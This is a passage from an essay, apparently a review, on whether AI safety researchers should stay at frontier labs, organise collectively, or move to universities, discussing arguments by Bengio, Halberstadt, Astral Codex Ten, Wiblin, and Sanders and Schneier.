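Bengio would dispute the score of 10. If safety work mainly helps a company release dangerous models sooner, its score could be negative. Even then, a researcher could claim to do less harm than whoever would otherwise take the job. That reasoning justifies too much, because it would also support helping to build more powerful models, provided the researcher was slightly more careful than their replacement. Halberstadt acknowledges this problem and admits having no clear answer.

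Halberstadt also told the commenter that the advice was for people whose alternative was an ordinary software job, and that anyone with a more useful safety role elsewhere should keep it. Halberstadt and Bengio therefore disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest, since Bengio is offering his readers safety work outside the labs.

Researchers also commonly stay because they think a careful lab should be ahead of careless ones. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab* points out that this argument can't hold for every lab at once, so it might justify working for one particular company but not for whichever one makes an offer.

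If Bengio is right, people who stay will gradually talk themselves out of their worries or decide that nothing they do matters. Evan Hubinger's public warning about extinction is evidence against the first prediction, at least in his case, and Benton says many of his former colleagues at Anthropic are terrified. The second prediction has more support, as Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon describing an atmosphere "of almost resignation" at work. Surveying the same employees about risk every year would be a much better test than relying on a few public statements.

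People who argue for staying at AI companies expect worried insiders to change what the companies do. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal safety tests, which is the kind of decision insiders hope to influence. Alex Turner, however, spent months trying to change Google's military policy and failed, which suggests the opposite. The argument for staying would be much weaker if companies repeatedly overruled their safety staff on important decisions, or if equally committed people filled the safety posts after mass resignations.

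### Staying together

A company can easily ignore a researcher who objects alone. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* proposes that safety-minded staff organise, with or without an official union. US labour law protects "concerted activity" by as few as two workers, and a company may not fire people for striking over working conditions. Employees lose that protection if they strike over a safety question unrelated to their working conditions, but the essay argues that a company would still hesitate to dismiss dozens of leading researchers because they are so hard to replace.

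Organised staff could demand whistleblower protections, fair disciplinary procedures and more openness about how a lab uses its computing power. They could likewise ask for written publication rules and a right of appeal, which would help researchers who lack Carlini's or Carlsmith's bargaining power. More ambitiously, staff at two labs could jointly refuse to build a type of model whose reasoning people can't read, so that neither lab would fall behind the other. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that such a deal might be on the edge of legality.

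Threats to leave give these demands their force. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that public criticism works partly because companies fear their staff will decide they are working for "the bad guys", which would make hiring harder. If he is right, people who resign publicly also make companies more likely to listen to those who stay.

Organising should therefore reduce resignations among people who mainly want to change a rule, but it would do little to keep those who, like Coxon, do not want to take part in the race. If labs changed their publication rules and disciplinary procedures as staff demanded, and safety staff kept leaving at the same rate, those rules and procedures were probably not why they were leaving.

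### What universities could offer

Universities are an obvious option for researchers who leave AI labs or never want to join one. In *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue that universities should stop imitating technology companies and compete on public purpose, fairer pay and intellectual freedom. They think the hunt for individual geniuses is based on a mistaken view of how science works. In a large study of scientific publishing from 1900 to 2011, papers by bigger collaborations consistently had more impact.

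That evidence supports investing in teams, but companies have large teams too, and Sanders and Schneier's own examples include Google DeepMind's work on proteins. The evidence is little help in judging whether a university could keep a researcher who has a company offer.

Their proposal that universities raise pay for doctoral students and postdocs, and limit its growth for high-profile professors, is more promising. The AI researchers most likely to leave for industry are under 40, so the money would go to roughly the right people. Raising the pay of 200 junior researchers by $20,000 each would cost $4 million a year. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, enough to fund more than 3,000 such raises each year. A $20,000 raise can't match an industry salary, but it might keep someone who would leave only because they couldn't afford their rent.

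Sanders and Schneier cite Apertus, a language model that two Swiss universities built with the national supercomputing centre, as an example of public purpose. Its weights, code, training data and development process are open. Safety researchers can therefore trace how training produced a particular behaviour, and anyone can check their work. But Apertus isn't meant to compete with frontier models, so it may not show the behaviours that worry safety researchers most.

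Sanders and Schneier also want tenure and promotion committees to reward academics who advise governments, explain research to the public or maintain open-source software. This could matter a good deal in AI safety, where researchers may get little publication credit for a useful test or tool. Finally, they ask universities to protect researchers from corporate and political interference. American universities may struggle to promise that while they face large losses of federal funding and threats of investigation.

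If the proposal is right, universities that make these changes will keep more of their young AI researchers than similar universities that don't, even if company salaries stay far higher. Economists could test this with a difference-in-differences study. If both groups lost people at the same rate, the changes would be a poor way to keep researchers, even if they helped recruit them.
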